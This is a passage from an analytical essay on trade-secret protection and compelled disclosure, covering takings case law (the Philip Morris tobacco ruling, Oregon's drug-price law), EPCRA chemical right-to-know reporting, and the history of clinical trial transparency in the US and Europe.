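The argument from market access failed in a later tobacco case. Judge Torruella wrote that Massachusetts required manufacturers to give the state a list of every ingredient besides tobacco in each brand, by relative amount. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". A panel of the federal appeals court in Boston first upheld the law. Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, reports that the panel found no less burdensome alternative and reasoned that consumers would be better able to tell whether their brand contained harmful additives. The court then reheard the case and reversed that decision in December 2002, Wolf and Barzilay (2003) reported in *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure*.

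The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was a taking. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that one relied on a rule that regulation is automatically a taking if it wipes out all of a property's economic value. This judge thought that publishing a secret recipe does so. The other thought that the rule applied only to land, but that the Massachusetts law failed the *Penn Central* test.

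The disagreement matters for safety disclosures. Under *Penn Central*, a court can consider how dangerous the product is and what the company had been told to expect, but neither is relevant if publication is automatically a taking. That position is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*, where the Court allowed EPA to publish data from before 1972 without paying for them.

The court found the health benefits speculative and the law poorly designed to achieve them, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002). The companies' loss, by contrast, would be enormous. The court also held that Massachusetts offered nothing substantial in return for the lists, and could not make companies give up their secrets merely to keep selling a legal product. This is a weak distinction, because Monsanto also received permission to sell a legal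 product in return for its data. One real difference is that pesticide makers had needed a federal registration since 1947, so they were used to supplying information in order to sell.

Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy. Hattingh writes that the court instead found a reasonable expectation of secrecy in the American legal tradition, which had let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. But the Supreme Court had upheld ingredient disclosure for syrup in 1919 and fertiliser in 1937, so the wider tradition was more mixed. According to Musser, this is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

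### Oregon's drug-price law

The most recent major ruling applies the same test to a law about drug prices rather than hazards. The 2018 Oregon law covers drugs that cost $100 or more for a month's supply and whose list price has risen by at least 10% in a year. The manufacturer must report its costs, revenue, profit and the factors behind the increase. The state posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

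By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, as Judge Koh (2025) noted in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The total had passed 10,500 by December 2023, according to PhRMA, the industry association that brought the case. Oregon had published none of the information that companies claimed as trade secrets.

PhRMA argued that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking, and a trial court agreed. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling and rejected a separate claim that the law unconstitutionally compels companies to speak. All three judges rejected the takings claim. Judge Koh declined to treat publication as automatically a taking and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors favored PhRMA. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on speech but agreed about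 takings, because companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy in a state whose trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

PhRMA (2026) says in its petition to the Supreme Court that under this ruling a drug manufacturer can never bring a takings claim. That probably overstates the ruling's effect. PhRMA challenged the law as a whole before Oregon had published any secrets, and a company whose secret the state did publish might have a better case.

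The Supreme Court hasn't decided a case about the taking of a trade secret since *Monsanto*. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear PhRMA's challenge to Oregon's drug pricing law (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). About 70 to 75% of such requests lead to a full hearing, according to *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan 2026), a commentary from a legal group that wants PhRMA to win. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December. The AI company xAI, which has brought its own takings claim against California, supports PhRMA in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes and colleagues 2026).

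### How early exemptions raise the cost of later disclosure

Suppose two companies filed identical toxicity studies with EPA, one in September 1978 and the other in October, and both studies were trade secrets. EPA could publish both, but it might have to compensate the company that filed in September, only because of the promise Congress made in 1972. The danger to farm workers and the loss to each company would be the same.

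Hattingh infers from this that if a new disclosure law exempts all trade secrets, however relevant they are to safety, companies may come to expect that secrecy and rely on it when they invest. A later legislature that wants the information may then have to pay for it or defend its law in court. Hattingh was writing about state AI bills, but the argument applies to any industry whose rules are still new.

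Constitutional protection would mainly hinder attempts to obtain old information. Once the law has changed, a company knows the terms before it runs its next study. But products stay on the market for years, and outsiders often need the old studies to find out whether those products are safe. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that the argument from market access is also much weaker for old information, because a company cannot undo its decision to enter a market years ago.

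A law that merely exempts trade secrets from disclosure doesn't promise to keep them confidential, though. It more closely resembles the pesticide law before 1972, whose silence on confidentiality gave trade secrets no protection under *Monsanto*. But in the tobacco case, a long practice of leaving the secrets alone was enough to protect them. Legislators can't be sure which approach a court will follow, and the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to deter them.

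A public-interest exception is a simple precaution. Oregon had never used the one in its drug-price law, but Bea still counted the state's older exception against the companies. Musser suggests that when companies must submit information to get a licence or other benefit, the law should also avoid promising permanent secrecy. It should give them a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole scheme. Neither of these two measures is certain to work. Some scholars think that the absence of a promise defeats any takings claim, while others think that the government may not require companies to give up property rights to get a licence.

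### Should companies in a hazardous trade expect disclosure?

There is a good argument that early exemptions should matter less than this. A company that makes poisons ought to foresee that the public will one day want to know what those poisons do, whatever the current law says. The Supreme Court took this view of Monsanto's data from before 1972. Hattingh extends it to new industries, which cannot reasonably assume they will never be regulated just because they are not regulated yet. Courts have also traditionally given states more freedom to interfere with property to protect public health.

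PhRMA objects to this reasoning and denies that companies give up any expectation of confidentiality by working in a highly regulated industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). If they did, the constitutional protection would be weakest for the companies that must hand over the most information. The Supreme Court raised a related concern in *Monsanto*. EPA argued that federal pesticide law overrode any property right under state law, and the Court answered that the ban on uncompensated takings would then mean nothing.

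The argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A pesticide manufacturer should expect the government to ask what its product does to people, and a cigarette manufacturer should expect it to ask what smokers inhale. Neither has the same reason to expect officials to publish its production methods, unless those methods create the danger. And if the government explicitly promised secrecy, it can't fairly argue that the company shouldn't have relied on that promise.

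Even then, the government may owe less than the company loses. In a footnote, Blackmun distinguished the loss of an advantage over competitors from the loss of customers. If EPA publishes a study showing that a weedkiller damages the kidneys, a rival could use it to register a similar product, and farmers who read it could stop buying the original. The company may have a claim for the help its rival received, but not for the sales it lost because customers learned what the product does.

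## 1984 to the 1990s: Bhopal and the community right-to-know law for chemicals

The pesticide law let the public see studies of products that companies wanted to sell, but it did not require factories to disclose what they stored or released. Two accidents involving Union Carbide, an American chemical company, led Congress to require that disclosure as well.

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from the Bhopal plant of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The gas killed thousands of people nearby. Local doctors did not know what their patients had inhaled or how to treat them. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 another pesticide chemical, aldicarb oxime, leaked from that plant, and about 135 people needed hospital treatment.

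OSHA's 1983 rule already gave workers in American manufacturing plants some right to know about hazardous chemicals, but it did not cover people outside the plants. Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983 had passed laws that also covered residents. In October 1986, Congress gave residents nationwide similar rights in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), under which EPA issued its community rule.

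### What plants report, and to whom

EPCRA requires several kinds of report, and a company may withhold a chemical's name from all but one of them.

| Report | When it is due | Who receives it | May the company withhold the name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning information (section 303) | When plans change or the local committee asks | Local emergency planning committee | Yes |
| Emergency release notice (section 304) | Immediately after a leak above a set amount | State and local emergency officials | No |
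| Data sheets and yearly inventory of stored chemicals (sections 311 and 312) | Inventory by 1 March | State emergency commission, local committee, fire department | Yes |
| Toxic release form (section 313) | 1 July | EPA and the state | Yes |

The inventory of stored chemicals covers far more sites than the toxic release form. In April 2026, EPA put the number of facilities reporting under sections 311 and 312 at almost 469,000. Their reports are mainly for planners and firefighters, but residents can ask to see them.

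The toxic release forms go into the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that EPA has compiled since 1987. A plant in a covered industry must report if it has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in another way, according to *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide by the consultancy ALL4. For chemicals of special concern, such as mercury and dioxins, the threshold ranges from 100 pounds down to a tenth of a gram. The list had 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories in January 2026, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026).

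For each chemical, the plant reports how much it released on site, sent elsewhere, treated, recycled or burned for energy. Anyone can download the figures, with the plant's name, address and coordinates, from EPA's *TRI Basic Data Files*. The law doesn't require the plant to install new monitors, so many of the figures are estimates. EPA says 21,669 facilities reported in 2023. They managed 34.6 billion pounds of chemical waste and released about a tenth of it, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

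A large release does not necessarily pose a large risk. EPA warns that people are generally more likely to be exposed to a chemical in the air than to one in a secure landfill. Totals in pounds also do not distinguish a mild irritant from a carcinogen. Residents need to know which chemical was released to judge the danger, but its name is the only information on the form that a company may withhold.

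### A secrecy claim, step by step

Suppose the solvent plant uphill from the family uses 30,000 pounds of triethylamine a year as a catalyst. It washes the chemical out before selling the solvent, so a rival who bought a drum of the solvent would not find it. The plant stores 15,000 pounds at a time, and 4,000 pounds a year escape into the air. The company believes triethylamine makes its process cheaper than its competitors' and wants to keep its use of the chemical secret.

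The plant may withhold the chemical's name and registry number, but it must still report the 4,000 pounds. It replaces the name with a generic class, such as "amine compound #1", an example from EPA's *Instructions for Completing the EPCRA Trade Secret Substantiation Form* (2024). The "#1" distinguishes the chemical from any other secret amines at the plant.

A class name such as "amine" doesn't show which health effects a chemical has. Triethylamine, aniline and benzidine are all amines, but triethylamine vapour irritates the eyes and can make people see haloes around lights, aniline reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen, and benzidine causes bladder cancer. EPA must therefore identify the health and environmental effects of a secret chemical in the inventory and include them in the public database, according to *EPCRA Section 322*, the agency's commentary on the law. For chemicals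 in the other reports, this is the state's responsibility.

The company next prepares a complete and a redacted version of its report and of its substantiation. If it sends the complete version to state or local officials by mistake, it loses the claim. It must file a separate substantiation for each chemical, signed by the owner or a senior manager, and answer six questions:

1. How does the company protect the chemical's identity, and will it continue to do so?
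2. Has it told anyone outside government who is not bound to secrecy?
3. Which government bodies know the identity, and has any of them rejected a secrecy claim?
4. What does the company use the chemical for, and why would competitors want to know?
5. How would disclosure harm its competitive position, and why would the harm be substantial?
6. How far is the chemical available to others in products or releases, and what affects the cost of identifying it by analysis?

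The fourth question shows that the secret is usually how a company uses a chemical. Chemists know about triethylamine, but competitors don't know that this plant uses it as a catalyst. The company must explain how competitors could work this out from the chemical's name and the rest of the form, and say whether a patent or other publication has already linked the company to the chemical.

The claim could fail on the sixth question, because EPA, like OSHA, does not protect a name that competitors can readily discover. EPA considers what competitors could learn from the plant's environmental releases as well as from its products. If a competitor could readily detect triethylamine by sampling the air outside the fence, the claim fails. Heavy pollution may therefore make a plant's chemicals harder to keep secret.

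None of the six questions concerns how dangerous the chemical is, so a company claiming secrecy for a potent carcinogen has to meet the same standard as one claiming it for a mild irritant. The 1978 pesticide law, by contrast, made an exception for unreasonable risks. EPCRA deals with danger through separate rules for emergencies and for health professionals.

The company must refile its substantiation with every yearly report, even if nothing has changed, according to EPA's *Substantiation Form Requirements for Tier II Trade Secret Reporting*. This makes secrecy a recurring expense, although nobody has to review the new form.

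If a neighbour petitions for a chemical's name, EPA has 30 days to make its first review of the company's answers. If EPA finds them sufficient, the company has another 30 days to send evidence that they are true. A company that loses can appeal to EPA's general counsel and then go to court. A petitioner who loses can also go to court, but may have to contest partly redacted evidence. The law originally set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous trade secret claim.

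### When the company must give the name

Suppose a valve fails and 8,000 pounds of triethylamine escape. The company must immediately tell state and local emergency officials what leaked, roughly how much, and what precautions people should take. It can't call the chemical "Amine compound #1", because Congress didn't include emergency notices among the reports in which a company may withhold a chemical's name. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a street have no time to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, and they can't keep the name from the people they are trying to protect. The company must also send a written follow-up notice, which the public can see.

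The company does not have to mention the notice on its substantiation form, according to EPA's *Emergency release notification and trade secret chemicals*. An EPA reviewer might therefore not learn from the form that local officials had already received the chemical's name.

Section 323 gives health professionals a separate right to a chemical's name, even when the secrecy claim is valid. Treating doctors and nurses can get it under the conditions described earlier. The section also covers doctors, toxicologists, epidemiologists and nurses who work for local government. Under EPA's rule, they can ask for the name before anyone is ill, for instance to measure exposure in the neighbourhood or to study the chemical's health effects.

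This right helps people who don't yet suspect anything is wrong, but only if a local health department has the staff to use it. The official must also promise to release the name only as the company or the confidentiality agreement allows. She could tell the family that their air is safe, but might not be able to name the chemical she had tested for, so outside scientists would find it hard to check her work.

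In the example, each group would have the following information.

| Who | In an ordinary year | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | "Amine compound #1", amounts stored and released, health effects | The name, from the written notice |
| Fire department | The same, plus where the plant stores the chemical | The name, through emergency officials |
| Treating doctor | The name, on written request with a promise of confidentiality | The name at once if a patient needs emergency care, with any paperwork later |
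| Local health department | The name, on written request for a stated health need | The name, through emergency officials |
| EPA | The name and the full justification | No change |

It is hardest to justify withholding a chemical's name from the fire department, whose crews may have to enter the building but know the chemical only by its class and hazards until something leaks. EPA acknowledges that giving local planners the names could help them prepare, but decided against it because planning committees can include members of the public and of industry, possibly a competitor's employee. That is a good reason not to send the name to the whole committee, but a weaker one for keeping it from the fire chief, who could sign the same confidentiality agreement as a doctor.

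The opposite rule applies to a chemical's location. If the company asks to keep the location confidential, the fire department and the emergency bodies still receive it, but EPA does not. The crews then know where the tank is but not exactly what it contains, although EPA has that information.

### How many companies claim secrecy?

Very few facilities use the procedure. EPA (2015) estimated that 332 respondents would file claims each year, at a total cost of $206,155. In December 2025 it expected 283 claims a year, each taking about nine and a half hours, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks Comments on Trade Secret Paperwork Renewal* (2025), a summary of the agency's notice.

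Six months later EPA raised its estimate of the yearly paperwork from 2,689 hours to 7,021 because companies had filed more claims for 2023 and 2024. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) reports that 55 facilities would do this work, at a cost of $527,092. If each claim still takes nine and a half hours, the 55 facilities file about 740 a year, or 13 each. They make up only about one in 8,500 of the facilities that report stored chemicals.

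The low number suggests that most companies can identify their chemicals without losing much to competitors, or at least that secrecy isn't worth defending every year. Companies long claimed confidentiality much more freely under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which suggests that the right-to-know law's procedure discourages weak claims.

But the count leaves out some secrecy, because a plant that buys a mixture with a secret ingredient may know only the supplier's generic name for that ingredient, and it can report that name without filing a claim. EPCRA also requires little of the information that competitors would value most. In 1996 EPA considered requiring plants to report how much of each chemical they use and how much goes into their products. Companies objected that competitors could work out their costs and processes from these figures, and EPA never adopted the plan.

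### Did publication reduce pollution?

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by about 45%. The inventory's effect on this decline is hard to separate from that of other changes in those years, although supporters of disclosure often credit it. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA ran a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 chemicals. The inventory also began nationwide at once, so there is no comparison group of similar plants without it.

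James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) avoided part of this problem by studying the share prices of 436 listed companies on a single day, 19 June 1989, when EPA first released the figures. Hamilton estimated how each share price would normally have moved with the market and treated the difference between that and the actual change as the effect of the news. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Newspapers were also more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

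This is good evidence that investors learned something new from the inventory. It doesn't show that any company polluted less as a result, or that publication helped competitors copy anything. Investors probably expected clean-up costs, lawsuits or stricter regulation, and avoiding those is not a legitimate reason for trade secrecy.

In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen studied the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most when the figures came out. These companies later cut their emissions per dollar of revenue by more than others in the same industries did. This fits the idea that managers respond when investors punish pollution. But companies with unusually bad figures may also have had more cheap ways to cut emissions, and regulators may have been pressing them hardest. The study therefore supports the claim that disclosure reduced emissions but doesn't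 show by how much.

In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003), Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found that neither the first publication of the inventory nor later changes in reported emissions had a significant effect on Massachusetts house prices, measured by postal district. If residents had learned something important from the inventory, prices near the worst polluters should have fallen. Residents may not have read the data, or they may already have known which plants were dirty.

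Postal districts may also be too large to show the effect. *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values* (Janet Currie and colleagues, 2015) found that the opening of a toxic plant cut house values by about 11%, but only within half a mile. People therefore seem to pay to avoid such plants, at least when they can see them. Bui and Mayer's result is still a problem for the theory that informed neighbours drive the reductions, but less of one for the theory that investors, reporters and managers do.

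Some of the reported reductions may not have happened. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), pointed out that a plant's duty to report depends on how much of a chemical it handles, not on how much it releases. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000 one year, then processes 24,500 and releases 1,900 the next. Its actual releases have fallen by 5%, but it is now below the reporting threshold and can stop reporting, so its releases seem to have fallen to zero. Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts in the 1990s.

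Her estimate is an upper limit, so the threshold leaves at least 60% of the decline unexplained. A plant may also have dropped below the threshold by using less of the chemical, which is a real improvement. But companies report their own figures, and these can be wrong even for plants above the threshold. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings.

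Publication therefore probably led some large, publicly traded companies to pollute less, but much less than the full 45% decline can be credited to it. Releases also did not keep falling every year. Companies reported 3.05 billion pounds for 2021, 3.28 billion for 2022 and 3.35 billion for 2023, although the last figure was still 21% below the level of a decade earlier (Borst 2025, E&E News).

### The inventory in late 2026

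EPA is still adding chemicals to the inventory. In February 2026 it added a salt of PFHxS, one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, and companies must file their first reports on it by July 2027, according to Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026). The inventory now covers 206 PFAS, according to EHS Today's article of the same title (2026). AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported that a separate rule, in force since August 2026, will align the hazard categories on the forms that firefighters receive with OSHA's.

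However, publication has fallen behind. EPA normally releases preliminary figures in July and complete ones in October. The preliminary figures for 2024 came out slightly late, on 5 August 2025 (EPA 2025). Companies' reports for 2025 were due on 1 July 2026, but on 4 November the public tools still had no figures newer than 2024, according to EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools*. TRI Explorer, one of the main search tools, was offline, and EPA had set no date for the next update of any tool.

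## 2004 to 2026: drug companies are made to disclose clinical trials

Regulators know far more about a new drug than the EPA knows about most industrial chemicals, because a company has to report its main trials to get the drug approved. But until the 2000s, companies largely decided which of those trials doctors and patients heard about. Hidden results on antidepressants and a flu drug led medical journals, legislators and regulators to take away much of that choice.

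### What the missing trials showed

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine in Study 329, a trial of 275 adolescents with depression. Participants took paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 journal article implied that paroxetine was safe and effective in children, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on medical ghostwriting, reports that a communications company wrote the 2001 paper and that SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who prescribed paroxetine for unapproved uses. The FDA had not approved paroxetine for depressed teenagers, but American doctors may prescribe any approved drug for unapproved uses.

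Researchers who reanalysed the trial in 2015 reached the opposite conclusion. In *Restoring Study 329*, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The paroxetine group also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The researchers read the original case records of 34% of the participants and concluded that the first analysis had put some suicidal behaviour under milder headings such as "mood lability".

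New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents but released only one, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil-Related Suit*. GSK called the charges unfounded. It settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues later used the published results to analyse GSK's complete set of paroxetine trials for anxiety and depression in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

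The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) defended GSK, saying the company had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative ones at medical conventions. If so, the FDA had the evidence while doctors were prescribing the drug on the basis of one favourable article. Telling the FDA did little for teenagers, because their doctors could prescribe the drug without its approval.

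In an internal document from 1998, which the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* reported in 2004, the company called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trials had not shown a benefit, because this would harm paroxetine's image. The company was afraid of losing customers. Competition does not explain its silence, because a rival would have learned little that it could copy.

Study 329 was not an isolated case. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) gives these results:

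| The FDA's view of the trial | Journals presented it as positive | Journals presented it as negative or questionable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 48 of 51 trials (94%) had succeeded, but the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The average benefit over placebo was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, and the gap ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Patients who overestimate a drug's benefit may accept side effects that they would otherwise refuse.

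Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own, but that 23 of these were included in articles that combined several trials. These articles seldom gave the individual trial's result on the question it was designed to answer, so readers usually couldn't learn from them that a trial had failed. The problem extends well beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples in the treatment of 40 conditions.

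Governments were among those who lacked the evidence on Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche. They had stockpiled it for a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* traces the belief that Tamiflu prevented serious complications to a Roche-sponsored analysis of ten trials, only two of which had appeared in full in journals. Regulators disagreed about the drug. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, approved product information saying that it reduced complications, whereas the American label said that nobody had shown this.

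In 2009 researchers from the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the full reports of the trials. Roche offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement. They refused, and Roche then sent parts of ten reports. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) described the failed attempt in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* and challenged the industry to defend its secrecy. Roche released the full reports in 2013.

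The review that followed in 2014 covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions, and it caused nausea in about one in 28 people. A 2015 analysis of patient-level data, funded indirectly by Roche, did find fewer admissions among people with confirmed flu, 0.6% with the drug against 1.7% without it. The dispute continues, but scientists can now examine the data, which governments could not do when they bought the drug.

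### Registration and deadlines for results

In September 2004, weeks after the GSK settlement, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. Registration let people find out that a trial existed, so they could ask for its results. The US government had opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies had used it fully. In 2005 the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months.

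A register entry states what the trial will measure, so a company can't quietly replace a disappointing outcome with a better one after seeing the data. But the editors could only refuse to publish, which wouldn't deter a company that didn't want to publish.

Congress therefore passed a law in 2007 that required results to be disclosed as well. The sponsor of most drug trials beyond the first, small safety studies must post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The summary must cover side effects as well as benefits. A rule in force since January 2017 extends the requirement to products that the FDA has not approved, but allows their makers to wait longer.

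Suppose a company finishes collecting the main data from a trial of a new drug on 1 March 2027. The results are due by 1 March 2028. If the company certifies by then that the drug is unapproved and still in development, it can wait until 30 days after approval, but no more than two years after certifying. Even if the drug never reaches the market, the results are due no later than 1 March 2030, unless the company obtains an extension for good cause.

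This confidentiality has a fixed end, and the company doesn't have to prove that its results are a trade secret to get it. It gives the company up to three years' lead over competitors who might learn from the trial. Meanwhile, patients in other trials of similar drugs may run a risk that the first company has already discovered. Sponsors must also post the trial's protocol, which is its detailed plan. They may redact trade secrets from the protocol, but they may not redact the results that the law requires.

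### Europe opens the full reports

Summary results leave out much of what the Cochrane researchers wanted. A clinical study report, which a company writes for regulators about a single trial, can run to thousands of pages. German researchers checked how well different kinds of document reported 12 essential items, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what side effects they had. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, register entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

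The EMA used to refuse requests for these reports. Two Danish researchers wanted the reports on two anti-obesity drugs and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. In 2010 the agency gave way and adopted a policy of releasing documents on request. *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012), a reply by European regulators to Doshi and colleagues, defended greater openness but warned that outside analysts can have biases and conflicts of interest too.

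Two American companies went to court in 2013 to stop releases under the new policy. AbbVie wanted to protect reports on Humira, its best-selling arthritis drug, and InterMune wanted to protect reports on Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring. Boehringer Ingelheim, which had requested InterMune's reports, was developing a competing treatment, so the concern about rivals had some basis. The EU's General Court temporarily blocked publication, but the vice-president of the higher Court of Justice set those orders aside in November 2013 and sent the cases back. AbbVie withdrew its case in 2014 after the EMA accepted some redactions, and InterMune later withdrew too, so neither case produced a final ruling on whether study reports were confidential.

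In October 2014 the EMA went further and adopted a policy of publishing study reports without waiting for a request, for applications filed from 2015 onward. It includes applications that failed or that the company withdrew. The policy defines commercially confidential information as information that is not public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. It also starts from the position that clinical data are generally not confidential in this sense. A company that disagrees has to argue for each redaction:

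1. The company sends the agency a copy of the report with the passages it wants to remove marked, and a written justification for each.
2. The agency checks each passage. It rejects a redaction if the information is already public, if it contains nothing innovative, if publication would serve the public interest, or if the company's justification is weak or irrelevant.
3. The company can respond before the agency makes a final decision.
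4. If they still disagree, the company has time to ask the EU courts to stop publication.

In the first year the EMA published 1.3 million pages. It accepted 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and these affected about 0.01% of the pages. This suggests that the agency considered very little in a study report commercially sensitive. But the work was slow and expensive. The EMA suspended most publication in late 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and did not resume it for new drugs until September 2023.

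The courts eventually ruled on the question that AbbVie and InterMune had raised. PTC Therapeutics, which makes the Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, tried to block release of an entire study report. Another drug company had requested the report in 2015, according to European Biotechnology's *EU General Court rejects industry's confidentiality claims*. MSD's animal-health arm brought a similar case over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The General Court (2018) ruled against PTC, finding no general presumption that such reports are confidential, and MSD also lost.

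Both companies appealed. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, took their side in an opinion that surprised many observers (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). The judges disagreed. They held that a regulator may presume that a class of documents is confidential but doesn't have to, and that the EMA had been entitled to examine the reports passage by passage. The EMA had redacted some passages.

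According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company that wants a passage withheld must explain, before the regulator decides, how its release could "specifically and actually" harm the company's commercial interests. PTC had not told the EMA which passages would cause harm or how, and its evidence came too late to count. MSD had not identified the passages even in court.

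EPA's community right-to-know rule also requires companies to justify secrecy claims, but the agency normally examines the justifications only if somebody petitions. An EMA official reads every justification before publication, which catches weak claims earlier but takes far more staff time.

### Rivals abroad and data exclusivity

The drug industry's best argument for secrecy is the one pesticide makers used, that competitors could win approval with studies they had not paid for if the data were disclosed. The sums are larger for drugs, since a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one drug's trials.

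Competitors can't do this within Europe because of data exclusivity, a rule that for a set period stops a regulator from relying on one company's trials to approve another company's product. Under the EU rules that applied to PTC, a generic manufacturer could read the report but couldn't apply on the basis of the original trials until eight years after approval, or sell its copy until ten. US law has similar periods, normally five years for a drug with a new active ingredient and twelve for a biological medicine, one made from living cells. These periods resemble the ten years of exclusive use that American pesticide makers have had for their studies since 1978.

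Data exclusivity protects the investment by limiting how competitors use the information, so there is less need to keep it secret. The TRIPS agreement also allows this approach. It requires governments to protect undisclosed test data from disclosure unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or governments take steps to prevent unfair commercial use of the data.

Like the protection for pesticide studies, this protection ends at the border, so a competitor could file a published EMA report in a country without data exclusivity. The original company's position there might even be weaker than before publication, because TRIPS protects only undisclosed data. The EMA tries to close this gap with terms of use that forbid readers from using the reports to seek product approval anywhere in the world. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, but only users who identify themselves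 and have a non-commercial purpose may download them. This is close to the "gardens" that Morten proposes. But foreign regulators are not parties to those terms, and the EMA has no inspectors in their offices to check which reports competitors file.

PTC and MSD argued that their reports could be misused, and the court held that a general claim was not enough. They lost partly because they explained the risk badly, so their loss doesn't prove that the risk is small. But a company with a real worry about a particular country is well placed to name the country, say whether it would accept a published report, and identify the pages a copycat would need. The company could then ask to redact those pages. Withholding the entire report would also keep doctors from learning about the side effects.

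Data exclusivity doesn't help against a rival that is developing a different drug for the same disease, because that rival doesn't need to file anyone else's data. It wants to know which measurements showed an effect, or how the first company detected a protein in the blood. Redaction works better here, because the details of a laboratory method usually matter less to a patient than the results.

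Exclusivity keeps cheaper copies off the market for longer. A competitor that won't wait would have to repeat the trials, giving some patients a placebo to learn what the earlier trials already showed.

### How many sponsors comply?

Many sponsors missed the American deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% by the date of the check. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. By the early 2020s the government could have imposed more than $5 billion in fines, but it had collected none. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021.

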